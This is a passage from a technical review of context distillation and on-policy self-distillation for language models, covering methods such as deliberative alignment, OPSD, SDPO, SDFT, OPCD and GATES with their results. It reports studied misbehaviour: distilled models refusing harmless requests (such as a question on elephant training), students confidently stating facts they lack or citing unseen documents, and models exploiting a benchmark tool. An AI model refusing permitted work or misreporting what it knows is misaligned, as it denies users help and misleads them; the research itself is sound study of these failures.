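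The team measured the effect with a safety reward model, a network trained on human judgements to score how safe a response is. A general safety sentence raised the scores, and a tailored template raised them more. Distillation helped most when the original answer was bad. It often made good answers vaguer, because the model gave too much weight to the safety sentence. Distillation on harmless requests also caused more unnecessary refusals. Meta therefore restricted the method to adversarial prompts and kept a distilled response only if the reward model scored it higher than the original.

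So the evidence that the method worked came from the same reward model that selected the training data. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) points out that the evaluations in the Llama 2 report still had a safety prompt in the input, so the wider safety tests don't establish how much the student retained either.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) moves written safety rules into a model's weights. The company first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then put the relevant part of its safety specification in the system prompt, had the model reason and answer, and filtered the results using a reward model with access to the rules. It removed the system prompts and fine-tuned the model on what *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes as triplets of prompt, reasoning and response. Finally, it trained the model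 with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

Snell's extractor deletes the teacher's reasoning, whereas OpenAI trains the student to reproduce it, so the student learns to recite rules that are no longer in its input. In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded request for payment methods that the police can't trace. The model o1 decodes it, writes "Let's check the policy", goes through what the policy forbids and refuses. OpenAI intends this reference to a source the model can't see. This can work because the model can memorise fixed rules, but if it misremembers a rule, it will cite the wrong version in its reasoning just as readily.

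OpenAI tested o1 with StrongREJECT, a set of attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. Compared with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1 resisted more of the attacks without refusing more of the harmless requests. Because the test compared finished products, and o1 also had reinforcement learning and time to reason before answering, the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from distilling the specification, or how accurately o1 remembers it.

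### Storing documents

*Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a student could learn new facts from news articles, Reddit posts, Wikipedia pages and Amazon reviews. In its method, *prompt distillation*, a model reads a passage, writes questions about it and, as the teacher, answers them with the passage in view. The student then learns to match the teacher's output distributions on these answers without seeing the passage. The student is the same network as the teacher plus a LoRA adapter, a set of additional weights that can be switched off to restore the teacher.

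The model wrote about 30 training questions for every test question, without access to the test questions. It wrote both questions and answers at a temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely tokens more likely and the text more varied. Some answers contained errors, but this did little harm because the training targets were the teacher's distributions, not the answers. After a wrong word, these distributions still showed how best to continue, so the student got some practice in recovering from mistakes. When the model wrote the answers at a temperature of 0.25 instead, accuracy on the Amazon reviews fell from 86.1% to 83.6%.

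How closely the student can match the teacher depends on the wording of the questions. With $c$ for the passage, $q$ for the question and $a_i$ for the $i$-th token of the answer, Kujanpää and colleagues write the average gap as a mutual information:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T(a_i \mid c, q, a_{<i}) \,\|\, p_S(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}))\big] = I(c;\, a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

This holds for the best possible student, so no student can reduce the loss below the right-hand side. That bound is positive for "What is the rated life of the seal?", which could refer to many pumps, and zero if the question names the pump. Many questions in the original test set made no sense without their passage, and the researchers had a larger model rewrite them.

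The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. Ordinary fine-tuning used the model's own answers as targets. In the last row, a search step put the seven most relevant passages in the model's input, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG).

| Method | Amazon | Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.5 | 61.9 | 31.2 | 16.7 |
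| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.2 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 71.5 |
| Prompt distillation | 85.5 | 94.9 | 92.6 | 77.6 |
| RAG | 87.1 | 97.1 | 94.8 | 81.3 |

Prompt distillation came within four points of RAG on all four sets. Training on the passages themselves worked far less well. In tests with the smaller Llama-3-8B, it scored between 31% and 63%, compared with 80% to 94% for prompt distillation. With a larger, 70-billion-parameter teacher, the Llama student did better on one set but worse on the other three, perhaps because it used capacity to imitate the larger model's style.

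Questions that combine facts from two passages were harder. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of such questions, the Llama model's score rose from 53.0% to 73.7%, compared with 79.5% with RAG. Each training question had covered a single passage, so the student had learned to combine facts to some extent without practising it. Storing the documents also reduced the model's general ability somewhat. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the Llama model's average over six subjects fell from 38.3% to 34.0% after prompt distillation and to 31.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. When half of each training batch consisted of unrelated instructions, on which the student had to match the original model, the average recovered to 37.2%.

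*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) compresses a model's *KV cache* and leaves its weights unchanged. The cache holds vectors called keys and values for every token of a text, which the model needs for each later token. It takes up 84 gigabytes when Llama 70B has a 128,000-token text in its input. A "cartridge" is a much smaller cache whose vectors are learned through training. The operator loads it in place of the document, so the content is stored in a separate file.

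Training a cartridge to predict the document's own text let it memorise the document almost perfectly, in 107 times less memory than the full cache, but the model then answered other kinds of question badly. The remedy, which the researchers call *self-study*, generates a more varied set of texts:

1. Cut the document into chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
2. Give one copy of the model a chunk and a general instruction, and have it write a message. The instructions are of five kinds, which ask for such things as a summary, a factual question or something creative.
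3. Have a second copy, with the same chunk in its input, write the reply.
4. Train the cartridge so that the model's distributions over this conversation match those of the model with the chunk in its input.

Using all five kinds of instruction in step 2, instead of one, raised accuracy on LongHealth, a set of questions about patient records, from 43.6% to 48.4%. Training the model to match the teacher's distributions did 3.7 points better than training it to predict the tokens of the same conversations.

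Averaged over the benchmarks, cartridges gave answers as good as those of a model with the full document, using 38.6 times less memory. The saving was about 10 times for the patient records and up to 100 times for questions about research papers. Because the teacher needs only one chunk at a time, the document can be longer than the model's input allows. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a cartridge on a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with few speakers, for a model limited to 128,000 tokens. With the cartridge, the model translated into English as well as it did with a hand-picked 60,000-token version of the textbook in its input.

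Training a cartridge takes about half an hour on eight high-end GPUs for each document, so it is worthwhile only when many people ask about the same text. The methods in this section all train on text that the teacher wrote with the document in its context. In 2026, on-policy training turned out to be worse than this approach at storing documents.

### Imitating someone who knows more

Askell and colleagues had already warned in 2021 that a prompt might teach a model an "honest-seeming facade", such as implying that it can book a flight. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a more general argument in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. He said that a pretrained model holds many facts with varying degrees of confidence, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to turn them into answers. If a person writes a training answer that contains a fact the model lacks, the model learns to state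 things it doesn't know, and if they write "I don't know" where the model does know, it learns to withhold knowledge. The right training answer therefore depends on what the model knows, which the writer can't see.

A teacher with privileged context never needs to write "I'm not sure", so the student has no examples of it to learn from. For example, the manuals for ten pumps might give ten different figures for rated life, and the student might have trained too briefly to remember which figure belongs to which pump. Every answer from the teacher starts with "The rated life is" and continues with the right figure. The student minimizes its loss by producing those opening words with near certainty and then giving each figure a probability of 0.1. These probabilities reflect its uncertainty, but a user sees only one confidently stated figure, which is wrong nine times in ten.

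Schulman's remedy was reinforcement learning, because the reward depends on the model's own answers. Suppose a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores −0.8 on average, so "I don't know" is the better answer. But if wrong answers score 0, as they usually do in RLVR, the same guess averages +0.1, and guessing is better than answering "I don't know".

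The most direct evidence for the argument comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They sorted factual questions by whether a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of the two groups. The model learned the unfamiliar answers slowly, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes on other questions, including ones about facts it had known before. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage. But they fine-tuned on short answers as fixed targets, without a teacher's distributions or many questions about each fact, so the effect may differ in size for context distillation.

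An experiment by Snell and colleagues is closer to the method this report covers. The teacher's prompt contained an altered fact and an instruction not to change unrelated ones. After distillation, the student applied the new fact to rephrased questions 79% of the time, up from 34%. On related facts that should have stayed the same, its score fell from 80% to 48%. The teacher scored only 58% on these with the prompt in its input, so most of the drop came from the teacher's own errors, which the student copied and made somewhat worse.

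However, Kujanpää's students did learn most of what their teacher taught them. A student that has stored the figure for each pump can rightly state it without hedging, so Schulman's objection applies only to the facts it failed to store. The published scores are little help in judging how students handled those facts, because the grading marked "I don't know" and a made-up figure as equally wrong. In on-policy context distillation, which several groups took up in early 2026, the student writes the text itself, but the teacher that scores it still has the manual and so still has no reason to express doubt.

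## January and February 2026: a better-informed copy scores the student's own text

Off-policy distillation gives a student little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) addressed this with on-policy training, a method from imitation learning in which the student trains on text it produces itself. Their loss sends no gradient through the sampling step, so it teaches the student to choose better next tokens in that text but doesn't reward it for producing text on which the two models happen to agree. They distilled a 3-billion-parameter model into students with 77 million to 800 million parameters. On-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic.

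Thinking Machines Lab argued for using on-policy distillation to train reasoning models in 2025, partly with figures from Qwen3's developers. Reinforcement learning raised a model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0 to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation from the same starting model reached 74.4 in 1,800 GPU hours.

These teachers were all stronger models than their students, but a group that wants to improve its best model has no stronger model to learn from. In January and February 2026, five papers proposed using the model itself as the teacher and giving it privileged context. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* names two conditions for on-policy distillation to succeed: the teacher and student should reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must offer something the student hasn't already learned. A copy of the student already reasons compatibly with it,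 so the privileged context has to supply what the student hasn't learned.

### OPSD step by step

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. Each training step of OPSD goes as follows:

1. The student receives a problem and writes one response, which stops at 1,024 tokens if it hasn't finished.
2. A frozen copy of the original model processes the problem, the worked solution, an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, and then the student's response. A single pass gives the copy's next-token distribution at every position of the response.
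3. The forward KL between the two distributions, with a cap on each token's contribution, gives a loss at each position. The program averages these losses over the response and then over the batch.
4. Backpropagation updates the student and leaves the teacher alone.

With $c$ for the worked solution, $v$ for an entry in the vocabulary and $\tau$ for the cap, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_i \sum_v \min\!\left( p_T(v \mid c, x, y_{<i}) \ln \frac{p_T(v \mid c, x, y_{<i})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<i})},\; \tau \right) \right]$$

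A term above the cap is constant, so its gradient is zero and it no longer changes the student's weights. In the two-token example from the start of this report, B contributed 0.805 to the forward KL. With a cap of 0.5, that term would no longer raise the student's probability of B.

The cap is there because the teacher's and student's predictions differ most on matters of style. Zhao and colleagues sorted tokens into mathematical ones, such as numerals and "equation", and stylistic ones, such as "wait", "maybe" and "so". For the smallest model, the average KL was 0.85 on stylistic tokens and 0.14 on mathematical ones. Without the cap, the stylistic tokens dominated training and accuracy fell.

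Some of this gap comes from a second difference between the two inputs. Qwen3 models have a "thinking mode", in which they reason at length before answering. In OPSD's main experiments, the student writes with this mode off and the teacher scores with it on. With the mode off for both, the gap in style was smaller but still large (0.68 against 0.12). The tests used thinking mode, with responses of up to about 38,000 tokens, so the students were trained on short, direct answers but tested with long ones. None of the paper's ablations removes only the worked solution, so they don't show how much of the gain depended on it.

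Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens brought no consistent improvement. Zhao and colleagues think early tokens matter more, because once the teacher has processed a long stretch of the student's text, the rest is easier for it to predict. The direction of the KL divergence had a larger effect than the token limit. On AIME 2025, forward KL raised the smallest model's score from 36.7 to 41.1 after 100 steps, while reverse KL lowered it to 35.0.

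The table gives avg@12, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. "Fine-tuning" means ordinary training on the worked solutions.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuning | GRPO, peak | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best single checkpoint | OPSD, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.3 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 62.8 | 63.6 |
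| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 43.4 |

A "peak" average combines the best score on each competition, even if those scores come from different checkpoints. For the 4B model, OPSD's best scores on the three competitions come from steps 25, 50 and 75, so no single checkpoint reaches its peak average of 63.6. The best single checkpoint averages 62.8, about the same as GRPO's peak of 62.7. GRPO's figures are also the best from a longer run of 500 steps, so both methods benefit from choosing checkpoints by their scores on the test questions. On this evidence, the two methods are about equal on the larger models, and OPSD is clearly better on the smallest.

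OPSD takes much less compute, though. For each problem, GRPO generates eight responses of up to 16,000 tokens, while OPSD generates one of up to 1,024, so OPSD's maximum is 125 times smaller. The choice of problems also put GRPO at a disadvantage. In the smallest model's run, more than half the batches soon had identical rewards within every group, so GRPO could learn nothing from them. However, OPSD needs a worked solution to every problem, and GRPO needs only the final answer.

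Zhao and colleagues report that training beyond 100 steps can make performance collapse. They also expect the method to fail on problems so hard that the model can't make sense of the solution. Other groups later found that some OPSD students cite the solution even though they can't see it, and that the method lowers accuracy in some settings.

### Feedback on the student's own attempt

The teacher's context can be feedback on the student's own attempt, such as an error message, rather than material from an outside expert. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses such feedback in a method called *self-distillation policy optimization* (SDPO). In one example, Qwen3-8B has to write a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and it writes code that includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." With that sentence in its input, the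 same model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens where the mistake occurs and nearly the same probabilities to most of the others.

A token's advantage is the log ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher with feedback gives it 0.02, the advantage is ln(0.025), or about −3.7. GRPO would give every token in the response the same advantage.

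SDPO samples several attempts at each question. If one succeeds, the teacher receives it as context for scoring the failed attempts. If none succeeds, the teacher receives the error message instead. When scoring a correct attempt, the teacher receives that same attempt as the "correct solution". The teacher should therefore predict the text almost word for word, and training makes the student more likely to produce it.

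On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues also tested science questions and tool use using only right-or-wrong rewards, where the only useful context is another successful attempt. SDPO beat the better of two GRPO variants in seven of ten comparisons. Its largest lead was on chemistry questions with Olmo3-7B (80.0 against 57.5), and it lost on biology with both models. These are the highest scores each method reached within five hours.

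Error messages provide a training signal before the model has solved a problem even once, when GRPO has none. Hübotter and colleagues took programming questions that the untrained model almost never solved in 64 attempts and trained on each question separately. SDPO found solutions with a third of the attempts that repeated sampling needed.

### Demonstrations, and what the model forgets

*Self-distillation fine-tuning* (SDFT) is a method for teaching a model a new task without damaging its other abilities. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) give the teacher an expert's response to the question and ask it to respond in its own way.

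They justify this with an argument from reinforcement learning. Suppose training maximises a reward $r$ and penalises distance from the current model $\pi_k$ with strength $\beta$. The best policy $\pi^*$ is then proportional to $\pi_k\, e^{r/\beta}$, which rearranges to

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

$\pi^*$ is unknown, but if the model with a demonstration in its input comes close to it, the log ratio between teacher and student can serve as the reward, so nobody has to write one. This requires a teacher that does the task well and stays close to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues checked both on a tool-use benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B made the right call 42% of the time without the demonstration and 100% of the time with it, although the demonstration contains the right call. The distance check is more informative. The teacher was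 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 nats for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

They then trained one model on three skills in turn: chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning. The model kept its earlier skills with SDFT, but with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined sharply once training moved on to the next. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a theoretical account, in which fine-tuning drives the probability of old correct solutions towards zero wherever they conflict with the new task, while self-distillation preserves the student's ability to produce them.

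Ordinary fine-tuning is especially harmful when a reasoning model trains on answers without reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think initially scored 31.2% on the medical task. Fine-tuning on such answers shortened its responses by almost a third and cut its accuracy to 23.5%. SDFT, which used the same answers as context, kept the responses nearly as long as before and raised accuracy to 43.7%.

SDFT also did well with new facts. Shenfeld and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025 and generated questions about them. The SDFT model answered 89% of the questions completely correctly, compared with 80% for a model fine-tuned on the question-answer pairs and 91% for a model with the right article in its input. On questions that used the facts only indirectly, SDFT scored 98% and fine-tuning 80%. But this comparison left out off-policy context distillation, the method that had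 worked best for storing documents. They did compare SDFT with off-policy training from the same teacher on tool use, and SDFT was better.

SDFT depends on how well the model can use a demonstration. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. It took about four times as long to train as fine-tuning. Some students also began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens suppressed these phrases, though Shenfeld and colleagues call this a heuristic fix.

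SDPO and SDFT update the teacher toward the student during training, while OPSD keeps it frozen. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) tested several update rates, using the final answer as the teacher's context and text that the teacher had written. A frozen teacher was close to the best setting on chemistry questions, and the fastest update rate left the student less accurate than before training.

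### System prompts and lessons from experience

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applied on-policy training to the fixed prompts used in earlier context distillation. Its method, OPCD, uses reverse KL and, by default, a frozen teacher. The teacher can be the same model as the student or a larger one.

Ye and colleagues also distilled context that the model writes for itself. The model attempts a problem, then writes down general lessons from its attempt without being told the right answer. It collects lessons from many problems into one long text, which becomes the teacher's context. In the version summarised here, they tried many such texts on validation problems and kept the best.

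| Task and model | Untrained | Context in the input | Off-policy distillation | OPCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Medical prompt, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Safety prompt, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

Frozen Lake and Sokoban are small grid games played in text. Each score comes from 128 games, so OPCD's lead over off-policy distillation is three or four games. The medical result is stronger, and OPCD also led on the medical prompt with the two other models tested. However, the off-policy baseline used forward KL, so the two methods differ in the direction of the divergence as well as in which model writes the text.

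In every row, both kinds of student beat the model that had the context in its input. A student that learned only the context should at best match that model, so training must have added something else. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) later reported gains from on-policy context distillation even when the context was unrelated to the task.

### Learning from actions without the reasoning

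Companies often hide their best models' reasoning and show only the actions. An outsider can see that a model looked up a customer by email and then fetched an order, but not why. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) used these actions as privileged context in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*. They tried three forms: the full tool calls, the names of the tools without their arguments, and a hint that the model in training writes after reading the actions.

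Their main method, π-Distill, differs from the others in that the teacher writes the text and also learns. Teacher and student share one set of weights. With $R$ for the reward and $o$ for a complete attempt, the two objectives are

$$J_T = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim p_T}\big[R(o)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S), \qquad J_S = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim p_T}\!\left[\frac{p_S(o)}{p_T(o)} R(o)\right] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$$

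Training maximises $\alpha J_T + (1-\alpha) J_S$. In $J_T$, gradients flow only through the predictions made with the privileged context. The teacher learns to succeed at the task, and the KL term keeps it close to the student's predictions. The student learns from the teacher's attempts in $J_S$, where gradients flow only through the predictions made without the context. Because the teacher and student share weights, the student can improve even at $\alpha = 1$, when training never updates it directly.

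The teacher has to learn because smaller models often can't use the actions at first. R1-Distill-Llama-8B failed its tasks even with the actions in its input, so Penaloza and colleagues had to fine-tune it on full reasoning before they could start.

They collected traces from a DeepSeek model whose reasoning is visible, so that they could compare training with and without the reasoning. The tasks were planning trips and serving a shop's customers. With Qwen3-8B, π-Distill beat the standard recipe of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even when that recipe used the reasoning and π-Distill used only the actions. They also tested OPSD, which adds a comparison like Zhao's, using reverse KL, to ordinary reinforcement learning. It beat the standard recipe in some settings but not all. The customer-service scores can't be compared with other results on that benchmark, because they replaced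 the simulated customer and removed a tool that models had exploited.

The table sets the five methods side by side, with the settings that each group used in practice.

| Method | Teacher's privileged context | Writer of the text | Divergence | Teacher's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPSD | Worked solution | Student | Forward KL, capped | Frozen |
| SDPO | Feedback or a successful attempt | Student | Jensen–Shannon, a symmetric mix of both directions | Follow the student slowly, or stay partly tied to the original |
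| SDFT | Expert demonstration | Student | Forward KL | Moving average of the student's |
| OPCD | System prompt or written lessons | Student | Reverse KL | Frozen by default |
| π-Distill | Another agent's actions | Teacher | KL averaged over the teacher, plus a reward | Shared with the student and trained |

### What happens when the prompt comes back

Distilling a system prompt should make it redundant, so adding it back to the input should do no harm. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this in June 2026 in *When Context Returns*, using Ye's tasks and code with 14 combinations of task and model. Within each combination, every input had the same hidden text, so the student could in principle match its teacher exactly.

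They measured accuracy with and without the prompt. They also measured "harm", which is the share of the questions the student got right without the prompt that it got wrong with the prompt. Before training, the prompt raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on medical questions from 60.0% to 73.2%. After distillation, the model scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it. Harm was 15.7%. Across all questions, adding the prompt changed 11.7% of answers from right to wrong and only 2.2% from wrong to right.

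Wang and colleagues place 8 of the 14 combinations in a group where restoring the prompt is harmful. Restoring it lowered accuracy in nine combinations, though by 0.3 points or less in two of them. The serious falls, of 9 to 18 points, were in the medical example and three of the four game settings. In the other five combinations, the student was still at least one point better with the prompt, which suggests that it hadn't fully absorbed it. Each result comes from a single training run. The harm figures for mathematics and the games are hard to interpret because the researchers sampled those responses at random, and two samples from the same input would sometimes disagree too.

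The likely cause is that the distillation loss covers only what the student does without the prompt. Training changes the weights, and nothing constrains how the changed weights respond to the prompt. Wang and colleagues add a term for this, which they call *no-context anchoring*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{sg}[p_S(\cdot \mid x)] \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid c, x)\big)$$

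The notation $\mathrm{sg}$ means that no gradient flows through the student's distribution without the prompt, so it acts as a fixed target, and training pulls the distribution with the prompt towards it. This requires one more pass over text that the student has already written. On the medical questions, the Llama model then scored 74.7% without the prompt and 75.3% with it, and harm fell to 1.6%. Harm fell in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average drop over all 14 was 7.2 points.

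In a test with a larger Llama model, training the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt made its accuracy with the prompt drop steeply early in training, and the student learned more slowly. But anchoring hurts performance with the prompt when the prompt is still useful. In one version of Frozen Lake, the distilled student won 86.5% of games with the prompt and 73.4% without it. Anchoring lowered the win rate with the prompt to 70.1%.

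### A teacher that reads a safety constitution

The other test from June concerned a student's answers without the prompt. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, gave the teacher a written set of safety rules (a "constitution") and used reverse KL to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that processes images as well as text. A constitution contains no answer to copy, so they had hoped to avoid the failures other groups had seen with worked solutions.

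The student became safer. Its score on VLSBench, which tests for hazards that depend on the image, rose from 68.6 to 99.5. On BeaverTails-V, judge models compared the student's answers with the untrained model's, so 50% means no change. The student won 64.5% of the comparisons on safety but only 25.0% on helpfulness. Its answers were also shorter and varied less when the same question was repeated. When asked how circuses train elephants, the untrained model described the methods and explained why they are abusive. The trained model said it couldn't help, condemned the practice in general terms and offered to talk about sanctuaries.

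The students' answers shared few words with the constitution, so they weren't repeating it. The teacher gave shorter and more cautious answers when it had the constitution in its input, and Wen and colleagues argue that reverse KL amplified this tendency by penalising answers outside the teacher's narrow range. Adding forward KL where the teacher was uncertain brought helpfulness back to 45.9%, but safety on BeaverTails-V fell to 50.8%, almost no better than before training. Wen and colleagues also offer a geometric model in which pushing a model towards safety also makes it less expressive. It assumes that safety and expressiveness are negatively linked, so it describes the trade-off but doesn't explain its cause.

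To fix this, they fine-tune the teacher before distillation, with the constitution in its input. Some of the training data is the original model's own answers to ordinary questions, which teach the teacher to keep its usual style when it has the constitution. The rest is safe answers by stronger models, which the original model rewrites and the researchers select to match its usual range of lengths. The student trained from this teacher won 77.8% of comparisons on safety and 81.3% on helpfulness. Some of the extra helpfulness came with a loss of safety, since this student scored lower than the student of the unmodified teacher on three other safety benchmarks, most clearly on VLGuard (81.1 against 91.7).

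Those stronger models' answers could account for much of the improvement. One baseline in the same paper is close to a reference-free control, because its teacher trained without the constitution and never received it. The baseline's student had win rates of 62.1% on safety and 62.7% on helpfulness, compared with 77.8% and 81.3% with the constitution. With a different model, InternVL-3.5-8B, the constitution added only five points on safety, and helpfulness was slightly lower.

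## February 2026: learning from a document-reading tutor without an answer key

Unlike a worked solution, a source document usually doesn't state the answer to the question. A model with the pump manual in its input still has to find the right table, and if the question is how many seals a plant will use in ten years, it also has to do some arithmetic. It can get this wrong, and there may be no answer key to check against. Stein, Huang and Goldstein designed *GATES* for this situation. The tutor (their name for the teacher) and the student are both Qwen3-4B-Base, and only the tutor has the document. The tutor answers each question eight times, and the method uses the question only if enough of the answers agree.

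### Eight answers and a vote

A training step covers 32 questions. For each, the tutor writes eight responses of up to 512 tokens, and the program compares their final answers. If at least four match, the question passes the *consensus gate*; otherwise, the program skips it. The student, which sees only the question, also writes eight responses.

Agreement among the tutor's answers is evidence that they are right, because a question usually has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones. Suppose the tutor gets a question right 70% of the time and its mistakes all differ. The chance that at least four of its eight answers are right is 94%, compared with 19% for a question it gets right only 30% of the time. So the gate keeps most of the questions the tutor can answer and drops most of the others. The gate fails if the tutor keeps making the same mistake, because a wrong answer that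 comes up 70% of the time is as likely to pass as a right one.

Most of the training signal comes from the tutor's text. With $x_i$ for a question, $c_i$ for its document and $y_{ij}$ for the tutor's $j$-th response, the off-policy loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,j} g_i\, m_{ij} \sum_t \ln p_S(y_{ij,t} \mid x_i, y_{ij,<t})$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 if the question passes the gate and 0 otherwise, $m_{ij}$ is 1 if the individual response passes its checks and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of tokens that remain. The targets are the tutor's words, including its reasoning, whereas Kujanpää's method uses the teacher's whole distribution at each position.

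The on-policy loss uses the student's own responses. Each token gets an advantage

$$A_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left( \ln \frac{p_T(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})}{p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\; -5,\; 5 \right)$$

and the loss is the average of $-A_t \ln p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, with $A_t$ held constant. This is the log ratio from SDPO with a limit on its size. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the tutor gives it 0.001, the log ratio is −6.2 and the advantage is −5. The limit rarely matters, since it takes effect only when one probability is more than 148 times the other.

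The off-policy loss has a weight of 1.0 and the on-policy loss a weight of 0.1. Another term, weighted 0.02, penalises the student for moving away from a frozen reference model.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote the questions in advance, and Stein and colleagues used 551 for training and 50 for testing. The question-writing procedure follows *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), in which a model reads a document, writes a question and extracts the answer, then tries to answer the question without the document. The model learns both roles by reinforcement learning, with the highest reward for questions it can answer about half the time. The instructions ban phrases such as "according to the text" and require questions that make sense on their own. GATES replaces SPICE's extracted answer with the tutor's vote.

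### Keeping the document out of the student's text

GATES has three safeguards to keep the student from referring to a document it can't see. First, the tutor's prompt includes an instruction not to mention the document, passage or text. Apart from that instruction and the document itself, the tutor and student have essentially the same prompt. Second, the researchers drop any question that contains a word such as "document", "passage" or "text". Third, they exclude tutor responses that contain such words from the distillation targets.

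The student's own responses must pass a format check, which requires a readable final answer in a box, but no filter removes responses that mention the document. The tutor's instruction not to mention the document may help, because the tutor should then give such words a low probability when it scores the student's text, and the on-policy loss would discourage them. But a word filter lets through any response that uses a figure from the document without naming the document.

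Stein and colleagues call these guardrails "essential" for preventing references to unseen evidence. None of their ablations removes the filter or the instruction, and they don't report how often any of their student models mentioned a document, so GATES doesn't test this claim. It is still plausible, because some of Shenfeld's student models referred to a text they didn't have.

### A 50-question test

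On the 50 test questions, the student's accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. It reached 54% when the gate was removed and everything else kept the same, and also 54% with ordinary fine-tuning on all the tutor's responses. Fine-tuning on the answers without the reasoning cut accuracy to 12% in one version and 10% in another. Stein and colleagues also tested the student on four public sets of mathematics problems that don't come with a document. The scores below are maj@8.

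| Training | MATH | AMC | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 9.6 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 20.2 |
| Fine-tuning on all tutor responses | 60.8 | 24.1 | 19.5 | 24.7 | 32.3 |
| GATES without the gate | 59.2 | 21.7 | 18.4 | 25.0 | 31.1 |
| GATES | 65.6 | 26.5 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 35.4 |

The 50-question test is too small to show that the gate helps. The gated student's 62% and the ungated student's 54% differ by only four questions, and each score has a standard error of about seven points. A paired comparison would be more precise, because every model answered the same questions. But even in the best case, where the gated student got everything right that the ungated one did, plus four more, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.125. The evidence for the gated student's eight-question gain over the untrained model is stronger. In the best case p would be 0.008, although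 it would be 0.08 if the student gained twelve questions and lost four.

An answer counts as correct in this test if it matches the reference answer from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which also wrote the questions. The model answered each question eight times, and at least five of the answers had to agree. If it consistently makes the same mistake, that mistake becomes part of the answer key, and a student that avoids it is marked wrong.

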